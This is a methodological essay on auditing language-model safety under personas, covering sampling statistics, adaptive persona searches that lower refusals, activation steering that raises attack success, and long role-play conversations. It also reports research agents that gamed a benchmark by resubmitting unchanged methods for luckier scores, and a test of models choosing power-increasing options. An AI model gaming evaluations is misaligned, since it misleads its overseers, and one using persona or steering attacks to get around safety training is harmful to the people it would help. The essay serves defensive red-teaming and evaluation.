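Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in its original form and four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. The average rate of unsafe answers varied only from about 8% to 13% across the forms. But depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe answer in at least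 one other.

On the two models tested with repeats, five repeats of the original wording at temperature zero produced no new unsafe labels for any of the 370 requests, while the other wordings produced them for 6.2% and 9.2%. Repeats therefore can't substitute for rewording. The percentages depend on these four forms, three of which used the same Chinese translation software.

A change of wording also has to keep the task the same. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on 520 requests and found that small changes to a prompt could significantly change the ASR. The changes included adding or removing a system prompt that told the model to be harmless, and an instruction about how to begin the answer. Those are different test conditions, so an auditor should report each one separately instead of treating the differences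 as noise and averaging them. The paper also reviewed 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse the ASR in more depth.

Harmless requests need the same check. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduces a set of 2,000 harmless prompts, with five paraphrases each, to find cases where a model accepts one wording and refuses another. In Zhou and colleagues' test, models refused some other form of 6% to 18% of the harmless prompts they answered in the original wording.

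### What repeats can and can't do

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much repeated runs vary for the running example's model, Llama-3.1-8B. Larsen gave that model and three others 876 harmful requests without personas, and ran each request five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or full help. On Llama-3.1-8B, 5.1% of requests received more than one label at temperature zero, and 23.6% did at temperature 1.0. The judge probably caused some of these changes, since it alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes on another model at temperature zero.

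Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is sensible for labelling individual requests correctly, but estimating a mean takes fewer runs. Even if chance accounted for all the variance in the running example that the persona term doesn't, one run of 24 personas on 380 requests would average it over 9,120 answers. Chance alone would then give a standard error of only 0.4 points.

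Repeated runs of the same item also have diminishing returns. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark. At those correlations, the design-effect formula makes ten runs of one item equivalent to between 1.05 and 1.6 independent observations. The formula also applies to refusal tests, though their correlations may differ from those for coding tasks.

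A user who keeps asking poses a different problem, because one unsafe answer may be all that user needs. If each answer independently has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repeated attempts on Llama 2-7B, an old model. With one answer per request, none of 50 plain harmful requests succeeded. With 100 answers per request at temperature 0.8, a judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was found that half of the requests succeeded at least once. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, while the researchers' informal reading suggested that about 42% had succeeded.

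The two results are consistent. If every answer had a 0.7% chance of being unsafe, about half the requests would fail within 100 attempts, yet a single round of 50 answers would contain no unsafe ones 70% of the time. The 0.7% is only an illustration, because some requests are surely riskier than others and a judge's false alarms also accumulate over 100 answers. The experiment used no personas, but its lesson applies to each cell of a persona audit. An auditor whose claim covers persistent users should choose K, the number of attempts per request, in advance and report how many requests failed at least once.

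### When no tested persona exceeds the bar

An auditor may care less about the mean than about how many personas are dangerous. Each persona then counts as one observation, which either exceeds the bar or doesn't. If a share s of the population exceeds it, the chance that n random personas include none of them is (1 − s)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for s gives a 95% upper limit on the share:

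upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random personas tested, none above the bar | Upper limit on the share above it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For all but the smallest samples, 3/n gives nearly the same answer. If the pool is a short list, slightly fewer personas are enough. For example, the auditor needs to test 51 personas to rule out ten or more bad ones in a list of 200 (5%).

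The limit holds only if the personas are chosen at random. Llama-3.1-8B passed with five hand-picked personas, none of which exceeded 10%. From those five, the formula would put the share of personas above 10% at no more than 45%, but the share in the full table is 67%. The formula also fails when an auditor searches for personas, because each choice then depends on earlier results.

The method still works if a few personas exceed the bar, but the auditor has to test more of them. To keep the upper limit at 5%, the auditor needs 93 personas if one exceeds the bar and 124 if two do. The auditor has to fix the number beforehand. Suppose an auditor plans to test 59, finds one bad persona, and extends the sample to 93 in the hope of finding no more. If 5% of the population is bad, this auditor will pass the model 7.5% of the time, instead of the 5% implied by the confidence level.

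The upper limit also doesn't measure how badly the remaining personas fail. Even if all 299 tested personas passed, a service with 100,000 user-written characters could still have 1,000 above the bar, and some of those might fail on every request.

### Personas tested on too few requests

The limit assumes that the auditor can tell which personas exceed the bar. With few requests per persona, some dangerous personas will look safe by chance. A persona with a true ASR of 5% has a 7.7% chance of showing no failures on 50 independent requests (0.95^50). The problem is worse for personas near the bar. If the auditor fails any persona with more than five unsafe answers in 50, one with a true ASR of 12% will pass 44% of the time.

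If m is the highest chance that a persona above the bar passes, the auditor can correct for it by dividing:

corrected upper limit = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) ÷ (1 − m)

With 59 clean personas, the limit rises from 5% to 5.4% if m is 7.7%, and to 8.8% if m is 44%. These limits hold only if the judge's labels are correct, so an auditor with an unreliable judge has to add the judge's error too.

Failing a persona for a single unsafe answer keeps m low, but it fails good models too often. A persona with a true ASR of 1% would fail 39% of the time on 50 requests, so a model with that rate under every persona would have almost no chance of passing on all 59 personas. The auditor can solve this by using more requests and allowing some unsafe answers. With a bar of 5% and 380 requests per persona, the auditor could fail any persona with 12 or more unsafe answers. A persona with a true ASR of 5% would then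 pass 3% of the time, and one at 1% would fail less than 0.1% of the time.

These calculations require independent requests. Ten topics in five wordings each are closer to ten independent requests than to fifty. The correction also assumes that the auditor's mistakes about different personas are independent, which is doubtful when the auditor tests every persona on the same 50 requests. If those requests omit the subjects the model handles worst, many dangerous personas will look safe at once. Drawing a separate random sample for each persona from a larger bank of requests avoids this.

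### Dividing a fixed budget

When the auditor wants the mean for a wider population of both personas and requests, and runs each combination once, the variance formula gives a simple rule for the best division:

P ÷ Q = σ²_persona ÷ σ²_request

The table applies the running example's values to four ways of spending the same 27,360 answers.

| Personas | Requests | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
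| 24 | 380 | 3 | 2.7 points |
| 24 | 1,140 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 72 | 380 | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 240 | 114 | 1 | 2.4 points |

Under the rule, the optimum is 80 personas and 342 requests, but the third row is practically as good. The fourth row is worse because 114 requests are too few to represent harmful requests in general. The auditor can improve on all four rows by keeping the bank of 380 requests and giving each of the 240 personas its own random sample of 114, which lowers the standard error to about 1.5 points. But the personas then no longer get the same requests, so comparisons between them are noisier and the auditor can't compute union coverage directly.

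A pilot can supply the values for the formula. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, estimates the variance terms first and then projects how reliable designs of different sizes would be. A persona audit could start with eight random personas and 50 requests, running each combination three times for a total of 1,200 answers. The pilot needs repeated runs because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out, a single run can't separate the interaction from chance.

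The pilot will estimate the repeat term well but the persona term poorly, just as a small pilot poorly estimates the spread within a stratum. Under the usual normal assumption, the true standard deviation between personas could be anywhere from two thirds of the pilot's estimate to twice it. A final audit planned around the estimate alone could have only a quarter of the personas it needs, so it is safer to plan for a larger spread.

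The best split between personas and requests also depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to show that at most 5% of personas exceed a threshold needs at least 59 personas and enough requests to classify each one. At 380 requests per persona, that is 22,420 answers. Lowering the limit to 1% with the same number of requests per persona takes 299 personas and 113,620 answers. Automatic judging makes that feasible, but someone also has to check 299 persona texts, which will be the larger burden for many audits.

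## Searching for the worst personas

Even when 299 random personas all pass, one persona in a hundred could still be dangerous. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 30,000 personas, or 11.4 million answers at 380 requests each. A determined user would probably find a dangerous persona sooner, because someone who gets a partial answer from a careless character will try other careless characters next. An auditor can do the same with an adaptive search, which uses the results so far to decide what to test next.

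### The search loop

The searcher, usually a program, proposes some personas and tests each one on a set of harmful requests. It keeps those with the highest ASRs, varies them to make new personas, and repeats. This beats random sampling only if similar personas tend to have similar ASRs. In the running example that tendency is weak, as the gap between low conscientiousness and the Reckless Antagonist showed, so a search will waste some of its tests on personas that resemble high scorers but score much lower.

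The auditor also has to divide the budget between trying new personas and further testing promising ones. With 10,000 answers, an auditor could try 200 personas on 50 requests each and get rough scores, or try 26 personas on 380 requests each and get more precise ones. Testing in stages is a sensible compromise. The auditor could try 200 personas on 20 requests each (4,000 answers), then the best 40 on another 80 each (3,200), and then the best eight on another 350 each (2,800).

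A similar choice arises when the program decides which personas to vary. If it always varies the current leader, it may spend the whole budget on small changes to one character. In *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li, Wen and colleagues rank the candidates with a formula that gives neglected personas a bonus:

priority = estimated ASR + 0.1 × √(2 ln N ÷ (n + 1))

Here N is the number of personas tested so far, and n is how often the program has already varied this one. If N is 100, a persona with an ASR of 55% that the program has varied nine times gets a priority of 0.65. One with an ASR of 40% that it has never varied gets 0.70, so the program varies that one first. The estimated ASR also counts the results of a persona's descendants (the personas made from it, directly or indirectly), with less weight for more distant ones. The program may therefore still choose a mediocre persona if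 its variations keep succeeding.

When the researchers removed the bonus, the search improved quickly and then stalled, especially on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the descendants' results made it improve much more slowly.

### What two searches found

Zhang and colleagues started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, after removing names and background details. They ran 40 rounds with ten new personas in each, tested every persona on the same 200 requests, and kept the 35 that the model refused least often. This produced about 87,000 answers and took four and a half hours. They then tested the best persona on 1,720 other requests from two public collections (520 from AdvBench and 1,200 from TrustLLM). They targeted two OpenAI models from 2024.

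| Target and requests | Refusals without persona | Refusals with persona | ASR without persona | ASR with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 22.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 33.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report that refusal rates fell by 50–70% across several models, and the drop was larger for these two. But the ASR barely changed on AdvBench and rose by six to eight points on TrustLLM. The search selected personas using a program that only detects refusals, and with the personas it found, the models stopped refusing but mostly gave harmless answers. The ASR came from a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, which checked for harmful content. An auditor who counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would have reported that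 the safety training failed almost completely.

The two judges' labels also conflict. Without a persona, GPT-4o refused 90.9% of the TrustLLM requests, yet 25.7% of its answers counted as unsafe, so at least a sixth of the answers were labeled both refused and unsafe. The researchers did see answers that opened with a refusal and then gave harmful information, but a sixth is a lot, and some of these labels are probably wrong.

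However, combining a persona with an existing attack that makes harmful requests look innocuous raised the ASR for GPT-4o-mini on AdvBench from 48.1% with that attack alone to 68.1%. An audit that uses only plain requests could miss this weakness.

Li, Wen and colleagues compared their search with this one on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the running example. Both searches started from the same 35 personas and used the same budget and judge (WildGuard, which labels both harmful answers and refusals). In each round, the researchers tested personas on 100 fixed requests and 50 new ones, so that a persona couldn't succeed just by suiting the fixed set. On Qwen, their search raised the average ASR of the personas it kept to nearly 90% within ten rounds, while the older one took more than 25 rounds to get there.

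The researchers then put the best personas to nine other sets of requests. These are the unweighted averages over the nine, with two of the sets shown separately:

| Target and requests | No persona | Older search | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of nine sets | 5% | 70% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongREJECT | 1.6% | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuardTest | 6.3% | 24.5% | 31.6% |
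| Llama-3.1-8B, average of nine sets | 4% | 56% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 1.0% | 60.1% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuardTest | 2.6% | 23.1% | 27.0% |

The new search did better than the other on every set for both models, but the difference between them is small compared with the gap between either search and no persona. For an auditor, running some search matters much more than choosing the better of these two. The personas clearly worked on requests that weren't used in the search, although one of the nine sets comes from the same collection as some of the search requests. The paper also shows a rise in ASR on other mainstream models, but it compares the two searches only on Qwen and Llama.

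Each search found personas that closely resemble one another. The average similarity between two of them, measured from their wording with 1 as the maximum, was 0.834 for the new search and 0.828 for the older one. For both searches, about a tenth of the pairs scored 0.9 or more. The researchers conclude that the new search doesn't sacrifice variety. The scores support this relative to the older search, but without a figure for the starting personas, they don't show how much variety both searches lost. An auditor shouldn't report 35 such personas as 35 separate weaknesses. If the claim is about union coverage, the search should score each new persona by the requests it adds to those already answered unsafely.

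### Giving the persona to the tester

Some automated tests assign a persona to the model that writes the attacks and leave the target as an ordinary assistant. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added such personas to RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests in many styles. They wrote personas for two expert testers (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). They also had a model invent new personas to suit each request. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers, with 2,000 attacks in each condition.

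RainbowPlus alone succeeded 11% of the time. The revisionist raised this to 28% and the strategist to 18%, while both ordinary users reached 13%. That two-point gain is close to what chance could produce, and the yoga instructor succeeded in a smaller share of the program's 200 rounds than RainbowPlus alone did (40% against 44%). The revisionist and strategist also wrote attacks that shared more of their vocabulary, so they explored less widely. Invented experts succeeded 23% of the time and wrote slightly more varied attacks than RainbowPlus alone.

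Deng and colleagues warn that their personas can be stereotypes and don't reproduce what real people with those backgrounds would try. The follow-up, also called *PersonaTeaming* (2026), keeps the choice between selecting a tester persona and generating one. The method can help find new requests, but it can't measure a persona gap, because the tester's persona changes the request.

Other automated auditors also invent the framing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents train small models to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including giving in to jailbreaks. One of the jailbreak benchmarks the agents trained towards used a role-play persona, so a model might have learned to resist that framing and little else. To check, Chen and colleagues ran Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another.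 For jailbreaks, the auditing model had to disguise a clearly harmful request in a framing it invented, such as a role-play, a hypothetical or a claim of authority.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and scored each conversation from 1 (a clear refusal) to 10 (concrete help). The trained models almost always did better than the untrained ones across all ten kinds of misbehaviour and conversations of one, three and five turns.

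Fresh framings are useful because a developer can't train on text that doesn't exist yet. But they make two models harder to compare, since one may have faced cleverer attacks. An auditor can fix this by saving the framings and testing both models on each one. The auditor should also count role-plays separately from framings that don't involve a persona, such as claims of authority.

### Why the winner's score is too high

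The highest of many noisy scores overstates the worst persona's true ASR, because a persona can score highest through luck as well as real danger. Suppose every persona in a pool has a true ASR of exactly 20%, and the auditor tests each one on its own random set of requests. The table gives the highest score the auditor should expect.

| Personas tried | Top score, 50 requests each | Top score, 380 requests each |
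|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 29% | 23% |
| 100 | 35% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 27% |

If 1,000 personas all had the same true rate, an auditor who tested them with 50 requests would report the worst-scoring one at twice that rate.

In the running example the error is much smaller, because Li and colleagues used about 380 requests per persona and the top few personas really differ from most of the rest. Low conscientiousness has an ASR of 41.4% and the Anxious Impulsive 39.2%, each with a standard error of about 2.5 points. If these were the true rates, picking the higher score would overstate the worst ASR by only about half a point. But their order would reverse on about a quarter of fresh sets of requests, assuming their errors are independent. The table is therefore good evidence that the worst ASR is around 40%, but only weak evidence that low conscientiousness is the worst persona.

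The persona that scores highest in a search may have won by suiting the particular requests used, so the auditor should test it on new requests and report only that result. Rerunning the old requests isn't enough. Suppose a persona scores 60% on 50 requests during the search and 48% on 380 new ones. The auditor should report 48%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 53%. If the auditor tests five finalists on new requests and reports the highest score, selection will again inflate the result somewhat. Using 99% intervals for all five allows for this, and would widen the interval in the example to about 41% to 55%.

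Chen and colleagues faced the same problem with training methods. They note that their best result is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. For some of their tests, they used one benchmark to choose among the leading methods and kept the Petri audits for the final check. They also caught 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, their agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A search program that retests the top personas and keeps only their best scores introduces the same bias, so it should average all of a persona's results.

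Testing on new requests doesn't remove the judge's errors. If a judge mistakes theatrical villains for helpful ones, a search will collect theatrical villains, and the same judge will repeat the mistake on the new requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a related case in which an attacker samples many answers to a request and submits the best one. The ASR is at least as high when the final judge picks that answer as when a separate scorer does, because the final judge will pick an answer it accepts whenever there is one. Li, Wen and colleagues used WildGuard both to guide the search and to score the final tests, so their high rates may partly reflect its errors. A second judge or a person should label the winning persona's answers.

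Chouldechova and colleagues also argue that two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. The highest ASR found in a search is a different quantity from the mean ASR of a random sample, and the highest ASR among 100 searched personas is a different quantity from the highest among 1,000. A buyer comparing two models therefore needs both to have been tested by the same searcher with the same search budget.

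### What a failed search shows

Suppose a search of 1,000 personas ends with a confirmed worst ASR of 6%. Apart from sampling and judging error, the true worst ASR is at least 6%, because one persona reached it. But the search sets no upper limit on the true worst ASR, and the bounds for random samples don't apply.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with equal budgets, the older search found personas that averaged 56% over the nine request sets, while the new one's averaged 61%. An auditor who had run only the older search would have underestimated the worst case. The worst of the 24 personas in the running example reached only 41.4% on this model. That study used other requests and another judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the list of 24 probably missed much worse personas.

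*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that an optimizer can work on the wrong part of the input or settle on something short of the best solution. The model that writes the personas may also be reluctant to write nasty ones. An auditor can check for such faults by running the same search on a model with a known weakness. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find one in the audited model is little evidence of safety. That failure is more reassuring if the search finds the known weakness every time, but it still doesn't bound how badly the audited model could behave.

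### Plotting the worst ASR against the budget

A single worst ASR doesn't tell a reader whether the search was still finding worse personas when the money ran out. A budget curve does, by plotting the worst ASR found after 10, 100 and 1,000 personas, for example. In the running example, an auditor who drew personas at random from the 24 would on average see this:

| Personas tested | Worst ASR found |
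|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% |
| 2 | 24.2% |
| 5 | 32.8% |
| 10 | 37.8% |
| 24 | 41.4% |

The curve flattens, but that is a weak reason to stop searching or to conclude that the worst persona for this model sits a little above 40%. The curve for any list levels off at that list's maximum, and the searches of Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that much worse personas exist outside this one. An adaptive search can also level off because it is stuck, as the version without the bonus did. A steep curve is still a good reason to keep searching. Several searches from different starting personas give better evidence about when to stop, especially if they level off at the same height.

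The curve should show confirmed scores. With raw scores on 50 requests, it would climb from 29% to 40% as the search grew from 10 to 1,000 personas, even if every persona had a true ASR of 20%.

### Forecasting rarer failures

Jones and colleagues tried to predict how the worst case grows beyond the sample tested. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would produce a given bad output. They then transformed the probabilities so that, at the dangerous end, the score should rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

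score = −ln(−ln probability)

They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small random sample and extended it.

An auditor could apply the same arithmetic to personas. Suppose that in a random sample of 1,000, one persona in 100 has an ASR of at least 20%, and one in 1,000 has at least 35%. The scores are −0.476 and −0.049, a rise of 0.427 for a tenfold rarer persona. Two more tenfold steps bring the score to 0.806, which converts back to an ASR of 64% for one persona in 100,000. If the top figure had been 30% instead of 35%, the forecast would be 51%. Because a selection error of a few points at the top of the sample can shift the forecast this much, the auditor needs to confirm the highest ASRs before fitting the line.

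In the tests on misuse, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is impressive for very small probabilities but of little use for an attack success rate (ASR), since a factor of ten either side of 5% runs from 0.5% to 50%. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method forecast too low a value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

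Another of their experiments is closer to a persona audit. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and measured how often it chose the misaligned option, such as increasing its own power, in two-option questions. Forecasts for single questions were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had pushed the probability of the misaligned option above 50%, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. When the researchers combined results over ten questions, which is more like an ASR, the two methods were about equally accurate. Choosing between two options is also much easier than writing a harmful answer, so the result may not carry over to refusals.

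These forecasts hold only for more random draws from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test users who adapt to the model's answers, so the line can't predict what an adaptive search will find. Within a single source, an auditor can check the method with little compute by fitting the line to 100 random personas and comparing its forecast with the worst of the next 1,000.

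## Reusing a persona set on other models, delivery methods and longer conversations

Building a persona list and confirming its worst personas can take thousands of model answers, so an auditor will want to reuse a good list on the next model. A list chosen on one model is a decent guide to another model's average ASR but not to its worst personas. If the auditor delivers the persona outside the system prompt, the earlier results may not apply at all.

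### The same personas on four models

Li and colleagues also ran their personas on Google's Gemma-3-27B and on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with the same requests and judge. These are the results under system prompts:

| Model | Neutral baseline | Mean of 24 personas | Persona gap | Worst persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 14.0 points | Low conscientiousness, 41.4% |
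| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 20.9 points | Psychopathy, 53.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.4 points | Narcissism, 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 24.6 points | Psychopathy, 48.3% |

To compare the order of the personas, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It starts by ranking the n personas from most to least dangerous on each model. With d as the difference between a persona's two places, and no ties:

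rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The highest value among the six pairs of models is 0.96, for two Qwen models from the same developer. The other five pairs, each from different developers, reach only 0.71 to 0.76, so a persona's rank can still change a lot between models. Between Llama and Gemma, a persona moves by four to five places on average. Low extraversion drops from 9th to 21st, and the Chaotic Risk-Taker climbs from 11th to 2nd.

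Rank correlation also ignores the size of the rates. If every persona failed twice as often on a second model, the correlation would be 1, but a mean of 8% would become 16%. A similar order is therefore a reason to reuse a persona list, but not to assume the same verdict. The first auditor passed Llama using five personas with a mean failure rate of 4.3%. The same five average 15.9% on Gemma, which clearly fails the illustrative 10% threshold, and 9.4% and 9.8% on the Qwen models, which narrowly pass.

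How well a shortened list works on another model depends on how the auditor shortened it. The five most dangerous personas on Llama average 38.5% on Gemma, not much above the 31.6% average for all 24. Gemma's own five most dangerous personas average 51.9%, and only the Dark Triad composite is in both groups.

Choosing personas spread across the Llama ranking works better. Taking every fourth persona gives four possible sets of six, depending on where the count starts. On each of the other three models, all four sets have a mean within about four points of the mean for all 24 personas, whereas six personas drawn at random would typically miss Gemma's mean by 5.5 points. But one of the four sets wrongly puts Qwen3.5-27B above Gemma, so six personas can't reliably rank models with similar means. These results apply only to this list of 24.

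Comparing models on a single persona is even worse, because the ranking can reverse with the choice of persona. Llama looks less safe than Qwen3.5-9B with a low-conscientiousness persona (41.4% against 35.2%) but far safer with a low-agreeableness one (11.3% against 40.5%).

### Changing how the persona reaches the model

Li and colleagues delivered the personas in three ways. The mean ASRs were:

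| Model | System prompt | System prompt and example dialogues | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Adding the five harmless example dialogues nearly removed the persona problem on Gemma and made little difference on Qwen3.5-9B.

Activation steering gives the model a persona without describing it in words. To find a direction for conscientiousness, Li and colleagues ran 200 pairs of sentences through the model. One sentence in each pair showed high conscientiousness and the other low, with similar length and topic. The researchers subtracted the activations (the model's internal numbers) for the low sentence from those for the high one, averaged the 200 differences, and scaled the result to a length of 1. While the model writes, software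 adds this direction to its activations at eight of its layers:

steered activations = original activations + strength × direction

The main test used a strength of 1. The software subtracts the direction for a careless persona and combines one direction per trait for a persona with several traits.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the Conscientious Cooperator, a persona high in conscientiousness and agreeableness, has an ASR of 3.7% by system prompt and 81.8% by steering, the highest steering ASR of the 24 personas. Its ASR rises in all eight domains, including from 4% to 100% in violence. The ASR for high neuroticism falls from 31.3% by system prompt to 8.7% by steering, the lowest steering ASR. The five personas that passed this model average 64.8% by steering, compared with 47.6% for the five that failed it.

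The reversal is much weaker across the whole list than in these cases. The rank correlation between the two methods on Llama is −0.37, and chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero about 7% of the time. It is safer to conclude that prompt results don't predict steering results on this model than to assume they predict the opposite. The Anxious Impulsive, for example, is near the top under both methods.

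Steering hardly changed the results on Gemma, where every persona scored between 9.5% and 11.7%, close to the unsteered baseline of 10.7%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety mechanisms of Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B withstand steering. That reading is less certain than the numbers, because a strength of 1 may have been too weak to produce a persona. A steering vector of fixed length has less effect in a model with larger activations, and the researchers checked only on Llama that steering expressed a persona about as strongly as a prompt did. On Qwen3.5-9B, the Competitive Achiever scored 10.0% when prompted and 44.5% when steered at the same strength.

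### Whether steering is just a stronger dose

On Llama, steering might have raised the ASR merely by making each persona more intense. Li and colleagues tested this by steering five of the personas at strengths from 0.25 to 2. At the weakest setting, the five had a mean ASR of 11.3%, about half of what they reach by system prompt, yet their order was almost fully reversed from the system-prompt order (rank correlation −0.90), which greater intensity can't explain. But the five include both the persona that steering made most dangerous and the one it made least dangerous, so the reversal in the full list is weaker than −0.90.

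A second check matched the intensity of steering to that of the system prompts. A judge model rated how strongly each Big Five trait came through in answers to 50 everyday prompts, on a scale from −2 to 2. A steering strength of 1 gave the closest overall match. At that strength, the Dark Triad composite still rose from 31.3% to 66.3%, but low conscientiousness fell from 41.4% to 29.5%, so steering doesn't weaken refusal under every persona. The match was worst for the Conscientious Cooperator, the persona that matters most here. It was off by 0.41, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 for the other two. That mismatch probably isn't enough to explain a jump from 3.7% to 81.8%.

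### Why a conscientious persona might refuse less

Earlier research had found a direction in models' activations associated with refusal. Li and colleagues measured its cosine similarity to each trait's direction. On Llama, conscientiousness had the most negative similarity of the five traits (−0.16), and neuroticism had the only positive one (0.08). Steering toward conscientiousness therefore pushes the model slightly away from refusal, and steering toward neuroticism pushes it slightly closer, which fits the two extreme results.

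The other results fit this account only loosely. Steering toward low agreeableness, openness and extraversion gives ASRs of 45.3%, 40.7% and 62.5%, far above the 3.3% baseline. Under the account, subtracting these traits should make the model refuse more, because they also point away from refusal. The signs of the similarities are also the same for all five traits on Qwen3.5-9B, where the mean ASR is only 9.4%. Li and colleagues call the account partial and specific to Llama. An auditor could use the similarities to decide which personas to steer first, but would still have to test them.

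### Two reasoning models

Li and colleagues repeated part of the study on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They used nine personas and the neutral baseline, with 160 requests each. Under system prompts the two models averaged 21.5% and 23.3%, similar to the models that don't reason first. The DeepSeek model wrote considerably longer reasoning than QwQ but wasn't much safer, so longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to make a model safer. A rough count of phrases suggested that QwQ's reasoning more often mentioned its rules and reversed an earlier decision, though the researchers treat that only as a lead.

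For steering, they raised the strength to 4 to get measurable effects. On the DeepSeek model, the Conscientious Cooperator was again the worst persona, at 60.0%, while low conscientiousness scored 9.4%. The neutral baseline scored 28.8%, more than the nine personas' average of 21.7%, so the finding applies to the Cooperator and not to steered personas in general. At a strength of 1, on half the domains, the Cooperator still scored higher, 51.2% to 33.8%. QwQ averaged 9.3%, with little difference between personas.

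All of these models have downloadable weights, each test was a single request, and the personas were deliberately extreme. Milder personas may well have smaller effects with either method.

### Which deployments need a steering test

Someone with only chat access can't steer a model, so steering matters when users can download the weights or when the developer steers the model before anyone uses it. *Steering Externalities* (2026) studies developers who steer a model for ordinary reasons, such as reducing refusals of harmless requests or making it answer in JSON, and leave the steering on for all users. Auditors have to run the persona list on that steered model, because users' personas will act on top of the steering.

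Combining steering with jailbreak prompts can be worse than using either alone. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering usually changed the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by less than 15 points. When simple jailbreak templates were added, the increase often exceeded 30 points for certain steered behaviours. If a developer confirms that it doesn't steer its model and keeps the weights private, the auditor can reasonably skip steering and limit the audit's claim to prompts.

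### Conversations of a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Six were open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families, and the seventh was Google's Gemini-2.5-flash. A system prompt told the model to play one of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The user either interviewed the character about its life or asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan.

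The researchers generated each conversation once, cut it at ten points between the first round and the last, and asked the model every test question at each cut, because running a new conversation for every question would have cost too much. An auditor can borrow this design, which takes 27,360 answers for one kind of conversation with three cuts, 24 personas and 380 requests.

The models stayed in character less as the conversations went on, and the decline was faster when the user was asking for help. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the ordinary model's had fallen by 41%. Personas caused extra harmful answers at the start, but fewer as the conversations continued. For example, Gemma-3-27B, playing a character called Mary Sibley, helped to stage a massacre for a television show at the start but refused to do so 102 rounds later. The models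 also refused more harmless questions after the interviews. Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest did so less over time.

In long, harmless conversations, a test at the start probably overstates the later risk. How much safety improves over the conversation is less certain, because the judge counted any answer without an explicit refusal as compliance, even a joke in character. When Gemma-3-4B played Michael Scott, the hapless boss from *The Office*, it answered a question about sniping a politician by talking about exposing the politician's failings. Answers like that make the early rounds look more dangerous than they were, and part of the later improvement may just be the model losing the character's voice. A service that repeats the character description every few rounds would probably also slow that loss.

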